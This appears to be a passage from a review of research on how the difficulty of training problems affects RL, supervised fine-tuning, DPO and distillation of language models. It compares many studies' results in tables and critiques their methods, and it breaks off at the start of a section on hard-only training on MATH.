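A feature label describes the text that activates the feature, but doesn't establish that the feature carries out the reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that were much more active on reasoning text than on ordinary text. They inserted a few words strongly associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. They then examined 248 of the remaining features more closely, looking for ordinary text that activated each feature and for paraphrased reasoning that did not. None of the 248 met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

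That definition is strict, and Ma and colleagues note that reasoning could be spread over many features. Still, the difficulty study is especially open to this criticism because its score selects features by the words they respond to.

A feature may also track whether an answer is finished. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) found features that separated high-reward solutions from low-reward ones. But 99% of the high-reward solutions contained a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones, and a simple classifier using only the words could tell the two groups apart fairly well. The paper concludes that the features mostly measured completeness.

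The feature results therefore describe how the models' language changed and suggest hypotheses about why accuracy changed. To test whether losing a feature caused a model to fail, the team could restore that feature's activity in a damaged model and see whether accuracy recovered.

### Turning hard problems around

The team proposes two remedies. One rewrites each hard problem so that the model reasons backwards from the answer. It hides a number in the question, gives the original answer and asks for the hidden number. Each number yields two rewrites with different wording, so a problem with five numbers can become ten new ones.

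Automatic rewriting can create new faulty problems, as the paper's example shows. In the original problem, a and b are the roots of x² − mx + 2 = 0, and the task is to find q, the product of a + 1/b and b + 1/a. Since ab = 2, q is 2 + 2 + 1/2 = 9/2. One rewrite replaces the 2 in the equation with z, states that q is 9/2 and asks for z. The stored answer is 2, but z = 1/2 also satisfies the new condition, z + 2 + 1/z = 9/2, so the verifier would reject a valid answer.

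The other remedy, Reasoning Feature-Guided Optimization, leaves the problems unchanged and uses the autoencoder during training. It adjusts the weight of each token by up to 20%, according to how much the reasoning features shift from that token onwards. When all eight rollouts get the same reward, it ranks them by how active those features are, so even an all-wrong group produces an update.

| Training method | AMC | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
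|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 41.0 | 72.2 | 10.0 | 25.4 | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Hard@8, as printed | 39.8 | 65.0 | 3.3 | 15.8 | 30.7 | 30.9 |
| Hard@8, rewritten | 43.4 | 68.4 | 13.3 | 26.5 | 32.7 | 36.9 |
| Feature-guided | 44.6 | 72.0 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 33.8 | 38.4 |

The printed hard@8 scores are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for the untrained model, so they are probably a mistake. Rewriting still gained 5 points over the 31.9% average in the paper's fuller results. This suggests that many hard problems contain something useful that the model can't learn from the original versions. But the rewritten set is also larger and more varied, which could account for some of the gain.

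The feature-guided method beat training on all problems by 1.7 points, but most of that gain came from two extra AIME questions. It also averaged only 0.3 points more than plain GRPO on medium@8. The team acknowledges that ranking all-wrong groups is risky, because if the features respond to the vocabulary of reasoning, the method will reward wrong answers for sounding well reasoned.

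## How model size, subject and answer length move the best difficulty

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* found that problems of medium difficulty worked best, but which problems count as medium depends on the model, the kind of task and the number of tokens the model may write. As in supervised fine-tuning, a problem that suits one model can be useless to another. Two experiments can therefore have different results for the best difficulty and both be correct.

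### Small models trained without the hardest problems

In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on four MATH subjects: algebra, geometry, number theory, and counting and probability. After brief supervised fine-tuning, they ran GRPO on either all five difficulty levels or only levels 1 to 3, which contain about 45% of the problems. Each run made one pass through its data, with four rollouts per problem.

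To save memory, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for each weight matrix W:

adapted matrix = W + B × A

B is tall and narrow, here with 64 columns, and A is short and wide, with 64 rows. For a 1,536 by 1,536 matrix, such an adapter has about 197,000 numbers to train instead of 2.4 million.

| Model | Training levels | All test questions | Level 4 | Level 5 |
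|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1–5 | 18.7 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 0.5B | 1–3 | 21.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 1.5B | 1–5 | 36.6 | 24.9 | 12.5 |
| 1.5B | 1–3 | 38.4 | 29.0 | 14.9 |
| 3B | 1–5 | 47.0 | 36.7 | 18.9 |
| 3B | 1–3 | 46.9 | 38.1 | 19.0 |

The 1.5B model did better on level 4 and 5 questions after GRPO training on levels 1–3 alone than after training on the full dataset. Shorter training doesn't explain this, because when Yadav and colleagues trained the same model on a random sample of all five levels, equal in size to the level 1–3 set, it did worse than with the full dataset.

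The size of the benefit is less certain. The level scores in the table give each subject equal weight, and two thirds of the gain at level 4 comes from geometry, where accuracy rose from 12.0% to 23.2%. When every question counts equally, the model trained on levels 1–3 solved 45 more of the 1,377 questions at levels 4 and 5, a lead of 3.3 points or about two standard errors. Each model solved 66 of the 444 level 5 questions whose answer is a whole number or a fraction, so the whole level 5 lead comes from questions with other kinds of answers, such as algebraic expressions, where the way a model writes its answer is more likely to affect the grade.

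### A limit of the model or of the training

Yadav and colleagues attribute the result to a "capacity boundary", a size below which a model can't express the reasoning that hard problems need. On this view, small models almost never solve hard problems, so the updates from those problems are mostly noise. Including levels 4 and 5 does hurt larger models less, lowering scores by 2.8 points for the 0.5B model, 1.8 for the 1.5B and 0 for the 3B.

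But the reward in this experiment could also have made hard problems harmful. A correct level 5 answer earned 8 points, a wrong one lost 2.3, and a response with no readable answer lost 6. Suppose that three of four rollouts on a level 5 problem give wrong answers and the fourth gives no readable answer. With a 0/1 reward, all four would get an advantage of zero and have no effect on training. Under this reward, ignoring small format bonuses, each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.58, so GRPO reinforces three wrong solutions. Such groups were probably common, because the 1.5B model trained on all levels gave no readable answer to 18.1% of level 5 test questions, compared with 3% to 8% at the lower levels.

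A test without adapters also weakens the evidence that hard problems lower accuracy. When the team trained all the weights of the 0.5B model, training on levels 1–3 alone matched training on the full dataset, so the hard problems still didn't improve accuracy but no longer clearly lowered it.

A model's existing ability seems to be a better guide to its best training difficulty than its number of parameters. The 3B model in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* gained most from training on level 4 and 5 problems. It was an instruction-tuned version that already solved 43.5% of the level 5 training problems, whereas Yadav and colleagues' 3B model solved only 19% of level 5 test questions even after training.

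The team also trained models on GSM8K and tested them on the MATH questions with numerical answers. The 1.5B model scored 44.6% after training on GSM8K, against 39.4% after training on MATH levels 1–3 and 39.0% after training on all MATH levels. At 3B, GSM8K training led by about 3 points. For the 0.5B model, the paper reports that GSM8K training did worse, at 16.3%, but its breakdown by subject implies about 25%, which would put GSM8K ahead at every size. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because the GSM8K runs made two passes through the data, used a learning rate three times as high, and gave partial credit for answers close to the right number.

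Adding harder problems can help when the model is larger. After a first stage of training a model based on Qwen2.5-7B, *SwS* (2025) added 40,000 synthetic mathematics problems to the training set and continued for 200 steps. It compared simple, medium and hard additions, graded by the model's accuracy after the first stage. The medium and hard problems slowed progress on the training set but gave more sustained gains on the tests, and the gains from the hard problems lasted longest.

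### Programming problems of one difficulty at a time

In programming, medium problems again did best, although they were medium for a much stronger model than the one being trained. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, write programming puzzles. Each puzzle gives a description and some example inputs and outputs, and the solver must write the function. The reward is 1 only if the function gives the right output in every case, including those the solver hasn't seen.

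To grade the puzzles, gpt-oss-120b attempted each one 32 times with its reasoning effort set to low. The team then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 3,036 puzzles from a single band:

- **Easy:** pass rates from 0.81 to 0.91.
- **Medium:** pass rates from 0.41 to 0.59.
- **Hard:** pass rates from 0.05 to 0.16.

They repeated each run with three random seeds and tested the models on LiveCodeBench, whose problems are sorted into easy, medium and hard. The paper presents the results as learning curves, without final scores. Training on easy puzzles gave the fastest early gains. Training on medium puzzles took slightly longer but matched or beat it overall, and gave better results on the medium and hard test problems. Models trained on hard puzzles improved much more slowly because rewards were so rare. They stayed behind on LiveCodeBench but kept up with the others on MATH500 and AIME 2024.

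Another of the team's runs also suggests that easy puzzles mainly teach easy programming. It used 20,000 synthetic puzzles, most of which were easy, with pass rates from 0.01 to 0.97. The gains on LiveCodeBench came largely from its easy problems, while accuracy on the medium ones fell. By contrast, the 1.5B mathematics model improved on hard questions after easier training. One possible reason for the difference is that an 8B model soon masters easy puzzles, which then produce few mixed groups.

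Qwen3-8B-Base is much weaker than gpt-oss-120b, so its pass rates were probably lower than the labels. The medium puzzles may have been hard for it, and many of the hard ones nearly impossible. The experiment supports the middle of these three bands, but it doesn't establish that a pass rate near one half is best for the model being trained.

The hard puzzles slowed learning, but there was no sign of the damage that some hard mathematics problems caused. The subject may explain part of this difference, because a model can guess a numerical answer such as "40" but is unlikely to guess a program that passes every hidden test.

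### When there are only a few hundred problems

With very little data, variety may matter more than the average difficulty. In *Learning from Less*, researchers at the company Snorkel AI trained Qwen3-4B on 100, 200 or 500 computer-generated problems, using adapters with about 100 million trainable parameters. They used three kinds of task:

- **Counting** asks for a number after several filtering steps, such as how many integers from 1 to 100 are even and divisible by 3.
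- **Graph** problems concern networks of points and links, such as finding the largest set of points with no links between them.
- **Spatial** problems ask where an object is, or which way it faces, after a series of moves and turns.

The study compared training sets of only easy problems, which at least 67% of ten reference models had solved, with sets split about equally between easy, medium and hard problems. There was no hard-only training set, and all the test sets were mixed.

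| Task | Training set | Before training | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting | Mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graph | Easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graph | Mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Spatial | Easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Spatial | Mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

On counting, 100 mixed problems did as well as 500 easy ones, which the paper calls a fivefold gain in sample efficiency. Most of the mixed set's advantage at 100 problems comes from a single failed run. The model trained on the easy set did well for 150 steps and then collapsed, with updates spiking to more than 850 times their usual size. With 200 problems, the mixed set led by only 3.4 points, less than one standard error on a 200-question test, and with 500 the easy set was ahead. Elsewhere the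 paper gives higher counting scores for the mixed sets, from 40.0% to 50.5%, but the 500-problem mixed set did worst there too.

That reversal may reflect unfinished training. Every counting run lasted 300 steps, so the model practiced each problem in a set of 500 a fifth as often as each problem in a set of 100. The mixed runs were still improving when they stopped. On spatial tasks, the mixed set led at two sizes and trailed at the third, always by amounts that chance could explain. The results make mixed data a reasonable choice for a very small training set, but they don't establish a general rule because each setting had only one run.

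### Hard because the answer doesn't fit

Graph problems were the exception, with easy training leading at every model size. The gaps are small, at 0.2 to 4.2 points, but the training records suggest a cause. The model could write at most 2,048 tokens per answer, and the mixed sets contained larger graphs, which take longer to describe and solve. The grader could find no answer in 67% to 73% of rollouts on the mixed sets, compared with 59% to 65% on the easy sets, often because the model had run out of tokens. Answers that lacked the required structure or ran too long earned −0.2, while wrong answers in the right format earned +0.1. Much of the training therefore went into getting the model to finish an answer. The mixed sets might have done better with a higher token limit.

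The effect can be large in strong models too. In *MagicBeanStalk*, a team from NVIDIA and three universities gave gpt-oss-120b eight attempts at each of 15,470 mathematics problems that OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano had failed at least once. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b failed all eight attempts on 33.1% of the problems. With 64,000 tokens, that share fell to 10.6%, so about 3,500 problems had looked impossible only because the limit was too low.

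Replacing GPT-5-nano with gpt-oss-120b at a fixed limit of 32,000 tokens also moved 32.3% of problems to a different category, though some of this movement is noise. When gpt-oss-120b had eight new attempts at about 1,250 problems it had previously failed eight times, it solved 9.5% of them at least once. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* estimates that, for a much smaller model, two such evaluations would agree on only 63% of the problems that either one labels hard. The 32.3% therefore probably overstates the difference between the two models, but the drop from 33.1% to 10.6% is much too large to be explained by this kind of noise.

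A higher limit helps only a model that can use the extra tokens. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* also raised the limit for Qwen2.5-0.5B from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens. The share of answers cut off fell from 9.6% to 3.2%, but the set of hard problems hardly changed, because the limit had not caused most of the small model's failures. The sets at the two limits overlapped by 90%, compared with 88% for two evaluations at the same limit.

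### Training for one model and one limit

*MagicBeanStalk* used these findings to build training data. With a 32,000-token limit, gpt-oss-120b failed every attempt on 6.3% of a collection of about 78,000 openly available mathematics problems and solved 12.2% on only some attempts. It solved the other 81.5% every time, so most of the collection was too easy for a model this strong.

In their method, a stronger model breaks each of the hard problems into simpler subproblems, writes harder variants of the simplest, and combines these into new problems with a similar structure. The team kept a new problem if gpt-oss-120b solved it between one and seven times out of eight and at least one correct answer finished within the limit. They then trained gpt-oss-120b with a limit of 16,000 tokens and tested it with several limits. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics tests.

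| Training data | 16,000 tokens | 24,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 72.5 | 75.9 |
| Original problems that passed the same filter | 67.1 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| New problems | 69.6 | 73.5 | 77.4 |

Training on the filtered original problems raised scores by nearly 6 points at the token limit used in training but lowered them by almost 4 points at twice that limit. The model may have learned to finish sooner, which helps under a tight limit but hurts under a looser one. Training on the new problems still helped at the doubled limit, though its advantage over no training shrank from 8.3 points to 1.5. But on 47 much harder competition problems, both kinds of training helped at all three limits.

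The training problems don't have to match the model exactly. The team also trained DeepSeek v4 Flash, which started with a higher average, on the same new problems without filtering them again. Its accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.9% at 16,000 tokens, though this was measured with only one attempt per question.

### One problem, three models

Suppose a small, a mid-sized and a large model have pass rates of 0.5%, 40% and 99% on the same competition problem, and each attempts it eight times. *CoScale-RL* (2026) calculates the average number of rollouts that carry a learning signal by multiplying the group size by the chance that a group contains both correct and incorrect answers.

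| Model | Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group | Useful rollouts out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5% | 3.9% | 0.3 |
| Mid-sized | 40% | 98.3% | 7.9 |
| Large | 99% | 7.7% | 0.6 |

The problem is too hard for the small model, useful for the mid-sized one and too easy for the large one. Giving the small model 64 attempts would raise its chance of a mixed group to 27%, but would take eight times as much compute.

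A token limit can make the problem too hard for the mid-sized model as well. If the limit cut off 49 of every 50 attempts that would have succeeded, the pass rate would drop from 40% to 0.8%, and on average only 0.5 rollouts out of eight would be useful. With a high enough limit, the model might learn to solve the problem 99% of the time, and the problem would then be as little use to it as it is to the large model.

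## Difficulty in supervised fine-tuning, preference training and distillation

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because none of its attempts earns a reward. In supervised fine-tuning, a worked solution gives the model feedback on every token, however hard the problem is. The inverse-U pattern nearly disappears under supervised training in some experiments, but in others hard examples still hurt performance, which suggests that missing rewards are not the pattern's only cause.

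### Easy training data for problems people can't check

Early work on this question began from a different concern, that people may be unable to supply correct answers to the hardest problems. Developers might then have to train models on easier problems and hope that the ability carries over. This is an instance of the scalable oversight problem, the difficulty of supervising a model on tasks that people can't reliably judge.

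Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much of the benefit of hard training data easy data could provide. They worked mainly with Meta's Llama-2-70B on school science, college science, general-knowledge trivia and GSM8K. In some tests they put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. In others they trained an adapter or a simple classifier on 160 examples. They scored each model on hard questions only and computed

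supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

where each term is the accuracy after easy examples, hard examples or no examples. If the three accuracies were 58%, 60% and 50%, easy data would have recovered 80% of the gap. The actual figure was usually between 70% and 100%. Adapters trained on GSM8K were an exception, as easy problems there prepared the model less well for hard ones.

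Easy data did even better when hard data cost more or contained more mistakes. When a hard example cost twice as much as an easy one, spending the same budget on easy examples usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions. On the college science questions, easy data also gave higher accuracy when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. But the benefit shrank as the training examples became easier relative to the test questions. For college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

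Hase and colleagues think a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. That is plausible for ten examples in a prompt, but we can infer little from it about long training runs meant to add new abilities.

### Reinforcement learning on hard problems alone

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used longer training and harder problems. They split MATH into easy problems (levels 1 to 3) and hard ones (levels 4 and 5). They fine-tuned Llemma, a 7B mathematics model, on worked solutions to the easy problems, then trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), GRPO's predecessor. Most runs rewarded correct final answers. One run also used an evaluator, a separate network trained only on easy problems to score each step of a solution.

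| Reinforcement learning | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All of MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| Easy problems | 42.0 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
| Hard problems | 34.0 | 9.2 | 21.0 |
| All problems | 42.0 | 10.7 | 25.6 |
| All problems, with the evaluator | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |

The model trained only on hard problems did worst even on hard questions. It solved 24 of the 262 questions at levels 4 and 5, while the starting model solved 32 and the model trained only on easy problems solved 37. Overall, easy-only training scored 6.4 points higher than hard-only training, a gap of more than two standard errors, although each condition was run only once. The set-up also favoured the easy problems, because the starting model had been trained on worked solutions only from levels 1 to 3, and PPO's second network began as a copy of the evaluator trained on those levels.

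The same paper also fine-tuned Llemma on worked solutions, which helps to isolate the role of rewards. The choice between easy and hard problems hardly mattered in this setting, though it had produced a gap of over 6 points under reinforcement learning. With one set of solutions, the model scored 19.8% after training on easy problems and 18.4% after training on hard ones. With another set, it scored 30.0% and 30.4%. Both times, training on hard problems led to one or two more correct answers on the hard questions.

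The last row of the table is also consistent with this. Training on all problems gave 25.6% with final-answer rewards at every level, and 29.4% when the evaluator scored the steps and only the easy problems had final-answer rewards. However, the evaluator was trained on human judgements of individual steps, so it added information as well as more frequent feedback.

### Limited transfer in both directions

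Difficulty does sometimes matter in supervised training. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi and colleagues argue that earlier studies overestimated transfer between difficulty levels because they relied on human judgments of difficulty and split their data into only two or three levels. They collected the published results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks, and used the Rasch model to estimate each question's difficulty from which models answered it correctly. They divided each benchmark into ten equal bins by difficulty, fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models on one bin at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

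Training on a bin helped most on test bins of similar difficulty. As the gap between training and test difficulty grew, the benefit shrank, and accuracy sometimes fell below its level before training. On MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of many academic subjects, training on the easiest tenth helped on neighbouring bins but did badly on bins from the middle of the range upwards. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins made models worse at easy questions. Accuracy on ARC barely changed, whichever bin was used for training. On GSM8K, Qwen models improved across many bins, while Llama models mostly did not.

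Human and model difficulty were also quite different. The number of solution steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the Rasch rating on GSM8K, but −0.08 on MATH. A set that people consider easy may therefore contain many questions that are hard for models, which would make transfer from "easy" data look better than it is.

The two studies also measured transfer differently. Hase's team compared easy training with hard training, whereas Kordi and colleagues compared each trained model with an untrained one. On ARC, no difficulty bin helped much, which counts as failed transfer by the second measure, though there may have been little to transfer.

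Many of the results are also noisy. ARC has 117 questions per bin and MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, has about 76, so an accuracy on MuSR can have a standard error of nearly 6 points. MMLU-Pro has about 1,200 per bin and is much more reliable. The hardest bins probably contain questions with wrong stored answers, as hard@8 did, and some of the harm from hard data could come from learning those errors. Missing rewards can't explain any of that harm, since the models saw an answer to every training question.

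### Why the best difficulty might rise with the amount of data

In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an inverse-U pattern in supervised fine-tuning and offered a theory to explain it. Their main claim is that the best difficulty depends on the number of examples.

For a controlled test they used iGSM, a program that generates word problems about quantities that depend on one another. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. (Results wrap around at 23 to keep the numbers small, so 8 × 7 gives 10.) The team first gave Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B some practice on problems with two to six or two to eight operations. They then fine-tuned it on worked solutions of a single difficulty and tested it on 50 problems at each level from 2 to 20 operations, averaging over three random seeds. They report four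 observations:

1. At a fixed difficulty, accuracy improves with more data and then levels off.
2. With a fixed amount of data, accuracy first rises and then falls as the training problems get harder.
3. With more data, the peak moves towards harder problems.
4. With a stronger starting model, the peak also moves towards harder problems.

Models trained on easy problems scored better on easy test questions and worse on hard ones. Models trained on a small number of very hard problems scored worse at every difficulty level, even though they had fitted their training examples. With more data, training on hard problems began to improve scores on hard questions.

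The formal argument starts from a known result in learning theory, a PAC-Bayesian bound. It limits how much worse a model can do on new problems than on the ones it trained on. Here the loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens of the correct solution, so a lower loss is better. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + C × √[(KL + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln n + 8) / (2n − 1)] + C × TV

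C is the largest possible loss on any example, and n is the number of examples. KL is the divergence between the distributions of model weights after and before fine-tuning, so it grows as training changes the model more. TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of test and training problems, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

The square-root term limits the generalization gap, the loss from learning too little from a finite sample. The TV term limits the extrapolation gap, the loss from testing on problems that differ from the training data. Liu and colleagues suggest that harder data widens the generalization gap because the model must change more to fit it, but narrows the extrapolation gap because the data is more like the difficult test problems. The best difficulty minimizes the sum of the two gaps.

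A simple example shows why that point moves. Suppose the generalization gap is proportional to d/√n, where d is the difficulty and n is the amount of data, and the extrapolation gap is proportional to 1/d. Their sum is smallest at a difficulty proportional to the fourth root of n, so sixteen times as much data would double the best difficulty. A stronger model needs to change less to fit the same problems. If that cut the generalization gap to a quarter, the best difficulty would also double.

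The bound supports this explanation less than it first appears to. As the paper acknowledges, the bound does not imply that harder data must increase KL. More seriously, the TV term does not distinguish easy from harder training problems in the paper's own experiment. Each model was trained on problems with one number of operations and tested on problems spread evenly over 19 such levels. Problems from different levels never coincide, so TV is 18/19 whether the training problems have 4 operations or 14. The formula therefore gives no reason for easy problems to transfer worse than harder ones in this experiment. The evidence for an extrapolation gap comes from the measured scores, and the theory is best read as a description of them.

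The pattern also appears in real data. The team fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 128,000 worked solutions from OpenMath, a large mathematics collection. They measured difficulty mainly by solution length, and repeated the test using the failure rate of a 72B model. With little data, the best problems were those that the 72B model failed less than 25% of the time, and with more data the best range was 25% to 50%. These problems were probably much harder for the 1.5B model in training than those percentages suggest.

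The team also tried dynamic fine-tuning, which scales each token's update by the probability the model already gives that token, so unexpected tokens have less influence. This method was less sensitive to difficulty and beat ordinary fine-tuning when there were few hard examples, but its performance levelled off sooner as the data grew. Large updates from unexpected tokens may therefore be partly why hard examples are harmful.

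### Hard images helped on photographs and hurt on drawings

The largest performance loss from hard supervised data occurred in models that take images as well as text. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5-VL models to name the object in a photograph, using 100 categories from ImageNet. They had each model answer eight times per image and called an image easy if all the answers were correct, hard if none were, and medium otherwise. They then fine-tuned on equal numbers of images from each group for 100 steps.

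They tested the models on new ImageNet photographs and on two sets that look quite different. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of the objects, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. The table gives the change in the 7B model's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
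|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +0.96 | +2.05 | +1.03 |
| Medium | +7.26 | +1.35 | +1.36 |
| Hard | +7.08 | −14.07 | −6.20 |

On ordinary photographs, training on hard images helped almost as much as training on medium ones, and slightly more for the 3B model. But hard training also lowered ImageNet-R scores by 14 points for the 7B model and 9 points for the 3B model, drops that the target benchmark did not show.

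When hard images made up just 5% of the training data, ImageNet-R accuracy was 3.7 points lower than with only easy and medium images. Hard images produced much larger gradients, so each step pushed the weights further. A lack of feedback can't explain the drop, because each hard image came with a label.

The hard set probably also contains wrong or ambiguous labels, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of difficulty. The damage doesn't appear on every task, either. When the team trained the 7B model to locate objects from a description, hard examples changed its scores by at most 1.5 points on each of the three tests.

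Lu and colleagues use these results to explain why reinforcement learning often transfers better than supervised fine-tuning. GRPO ignores zero-variance groups, so it filters out the hard examples automatically. When they filtered by hand and fine-tuned the 7B model on medium examples alone, its average on the four unfamiliar tests was 60.4%, compared with 59.5% for GRPO and 57.6% for fine-tuning on all the examples. Keeping the easy examples as well raised the average to 61.1% (the paper prints 62.10, but the four scores average 61.1). The benefit here therefore came from removing the hard examples rather than from training only on medium ones.

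This account covers only problems that the model fails on every attempt. If the model solves a hard problem by luck once in eight attempts, the problem still passes GRPO's filter, and the successful attempt gets a large advantage.

### Easy and hard pairs in preference training

In preference training, difficulty is usually a property of a pair of answers, not of a problem. A pair is easy if one answer is much better than the other and hard if the two are about equally good. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one without training a separate reward model.

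Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues compared easier and harder examples in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, assuming a perfect judge so that labelling mistakes would not distort the results. Easier pairs worked better for training judges, DPO and GRPO, especially with smaller models. The easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset with a fifth of the training compute, and the advantage remained when the judge's scores were noisy.

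In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) also found that difficult pairs hurt DPO, which they attribute to examples that exceed the model's capacity. Removing the difficult pairs gave most of the benefit, and sorting the rest from easy to hard added little. The harm was greater on a dataset known to contain wrong labels, so labelling mistakes probably account for some of it.

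Not every study reaches the same conclusion. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends pairs of answers that the model scores almost equally, and reports that training on a tenth of the data, chosen this way, often worked as well as training on the full set. Wibisono's result is the cleaner test of difficulty because it uses a perfect judge, but a large gap in scores may also mean that the preferred answer is better, and so a better example to learn from.

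Sun's team varied the difficulty of the problems themselves, using several rounds of DPO on solutions the model had written. With one starting model, training on easy problems gave 26.4% on MATH500, compared with 24.2% for training on all levels. With another, the scores were 34.0% and 29.2%. Neither advantage for easy problems is much larger than sampling noise.

### Distillation made difficulty almost irrelevant

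In on-policy distillation, which Wu's team used to combine specialists, a teacher grades each token of the student's own attempts. The advantage of a token is

ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.1, the advantage is about +1.6 and the student becomes more likely to write it. If the probabilities are swapped, the advantage is about −1.6. The calculation doesn't use the stored answer, so even a completely wrong attempt produces feedback on every token.

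Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, tested whether problem difficulty matters under this method. They had each teacher attempt problems from Big-Math four times, then trained students on 25,000 problems the teacher always solved, 25,000 it never solved, or 25,000 chosen at random. For every pairing of teacher and student, the three sets led to nearly the same average score on six mathematics tests.

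They also tried two more extreme sets of about 8,000 problems each, one from GSM8K and the other from the hardest part of DeepMath-103K, where problems score above 8 on a difficulty scale that runs to 9. The final averages differed by less than two points. Training on either set gave more than 80% of the gain from a varied sample of Big-Math, but generally not all of it, so a mixture of difficulties still had some value.

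Filtering problems by the student's own success made just as little difference. A 1.5B student averaged 41.4% whether it trained on all the problems, only those it had failed on all four attempts, or only those it had solved every time. Dropping just the problems it always solved gave 42.0%. For a 7B student, all four results fell between 52.1% and 52.8%.

The team concludes that the student learns the teacher's way of reasoning rather than the answers to particular problems. That would explain why a teacher can be useful on problems it can't solve. But the students had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the teachers may mostly have refined existing habits. The difficulty comparisons also used only mathematics tests, so they could not have detected a loss like the one on ImageNet-R.

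### Missing rewards and large corrections

These experiments suggest that hard problems cause trouble in at least two ways, and that only one of them depends on sparse rewards.

| Method | Who writes the training text | Feedback | Effect of the hardest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | The model | One reward per attempt | Often little learning, sometimes damage |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Someone else | Every token | Good results in some studies, damage in others |
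| On-policy distillation | The model | Every token | About the same as easy data |

Sparse rewards probably explain much of why models fail to learn from hard problems in RLVR. In Sun's experiments, hard problems caused a large deficit when models were trained with final-answer rewards, but almost none when they were trained on worked solutions. In distillation, where a teacher model provides a training signal for every token, problems with a pass rate of zero were as useful as any others.

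The damage in supervised fine-tuning, which sparse rewards can't explain, probably occurs because hard examples force the model to make large changes to fit text it would hardly ever write. The larger gradients from hard images and the results of dynamic fine-tuning both support this explanation. RLVR can produce large changes too, by rewarding a rare kind of answer until it becomes the norm, as happened with the bare "40". On-policy distillation may avoid the damage because the teacher corrects text that the student already tends to write.

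No study has tested this explanation directly. The experiments used different models, subjects and tests, and faulty labels could account for part of the harm in several of them. A direct test would train separate copies of one model on the same verified hard problems, using GRPO, supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation, then measure performance on easy mathematics and other subjects as well as the target benchmark. The answer matters in practice because giving a model more attempts at a hard problem can supply the missing rewards but does not limit how much training then changes the model.

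## What is lost without easy problems: forgetting and longer answers

Every problem in a training run updates the same weights, so learning to solve one problem can damage a model's ability to solve another. When the training set contains only hard problems, nothing corrects the damage to easier ones. Experiments suggest that training without easy problems can help a model solve a wider range of problems when it has many attempts, but makes it less reliable on a single attempt. Easy problems may also help keep answers short, though the evidence is weaker.

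### Forgetting common digits

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* first shows forgetting in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The researchers pretrained the network on data in which the frequency of the i-th most common digit was proportional to i^(−1.2), so the most common of the ten digits made up about 40% of the examples and the rarest less than 3%. They then trained it with GRPO on data that favoured common digits, favoured rare digits or covered all digits equally, giving a reward of 1 for the right digit.

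Training on common digits or on an even mixture lowered pass@k. Training on rare digits raised pass@k at first and then lowered it, because the network got steadily worse at the common digits. A network that started from random weights lost no pass@k with any of the three datasets. The team calls the underlying problem primacy bias, where what a network learns first holds back what it learns later. Consistent with this, networks with more lopsided pretraining needed more steps to learn the rare digits.

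A rare digit is unfamiliar to the network but no harder to read than a common one. The experiment therefore doesn't cover problems that are hard because they need many steps of reasoning.

### Hard-only training on MATH

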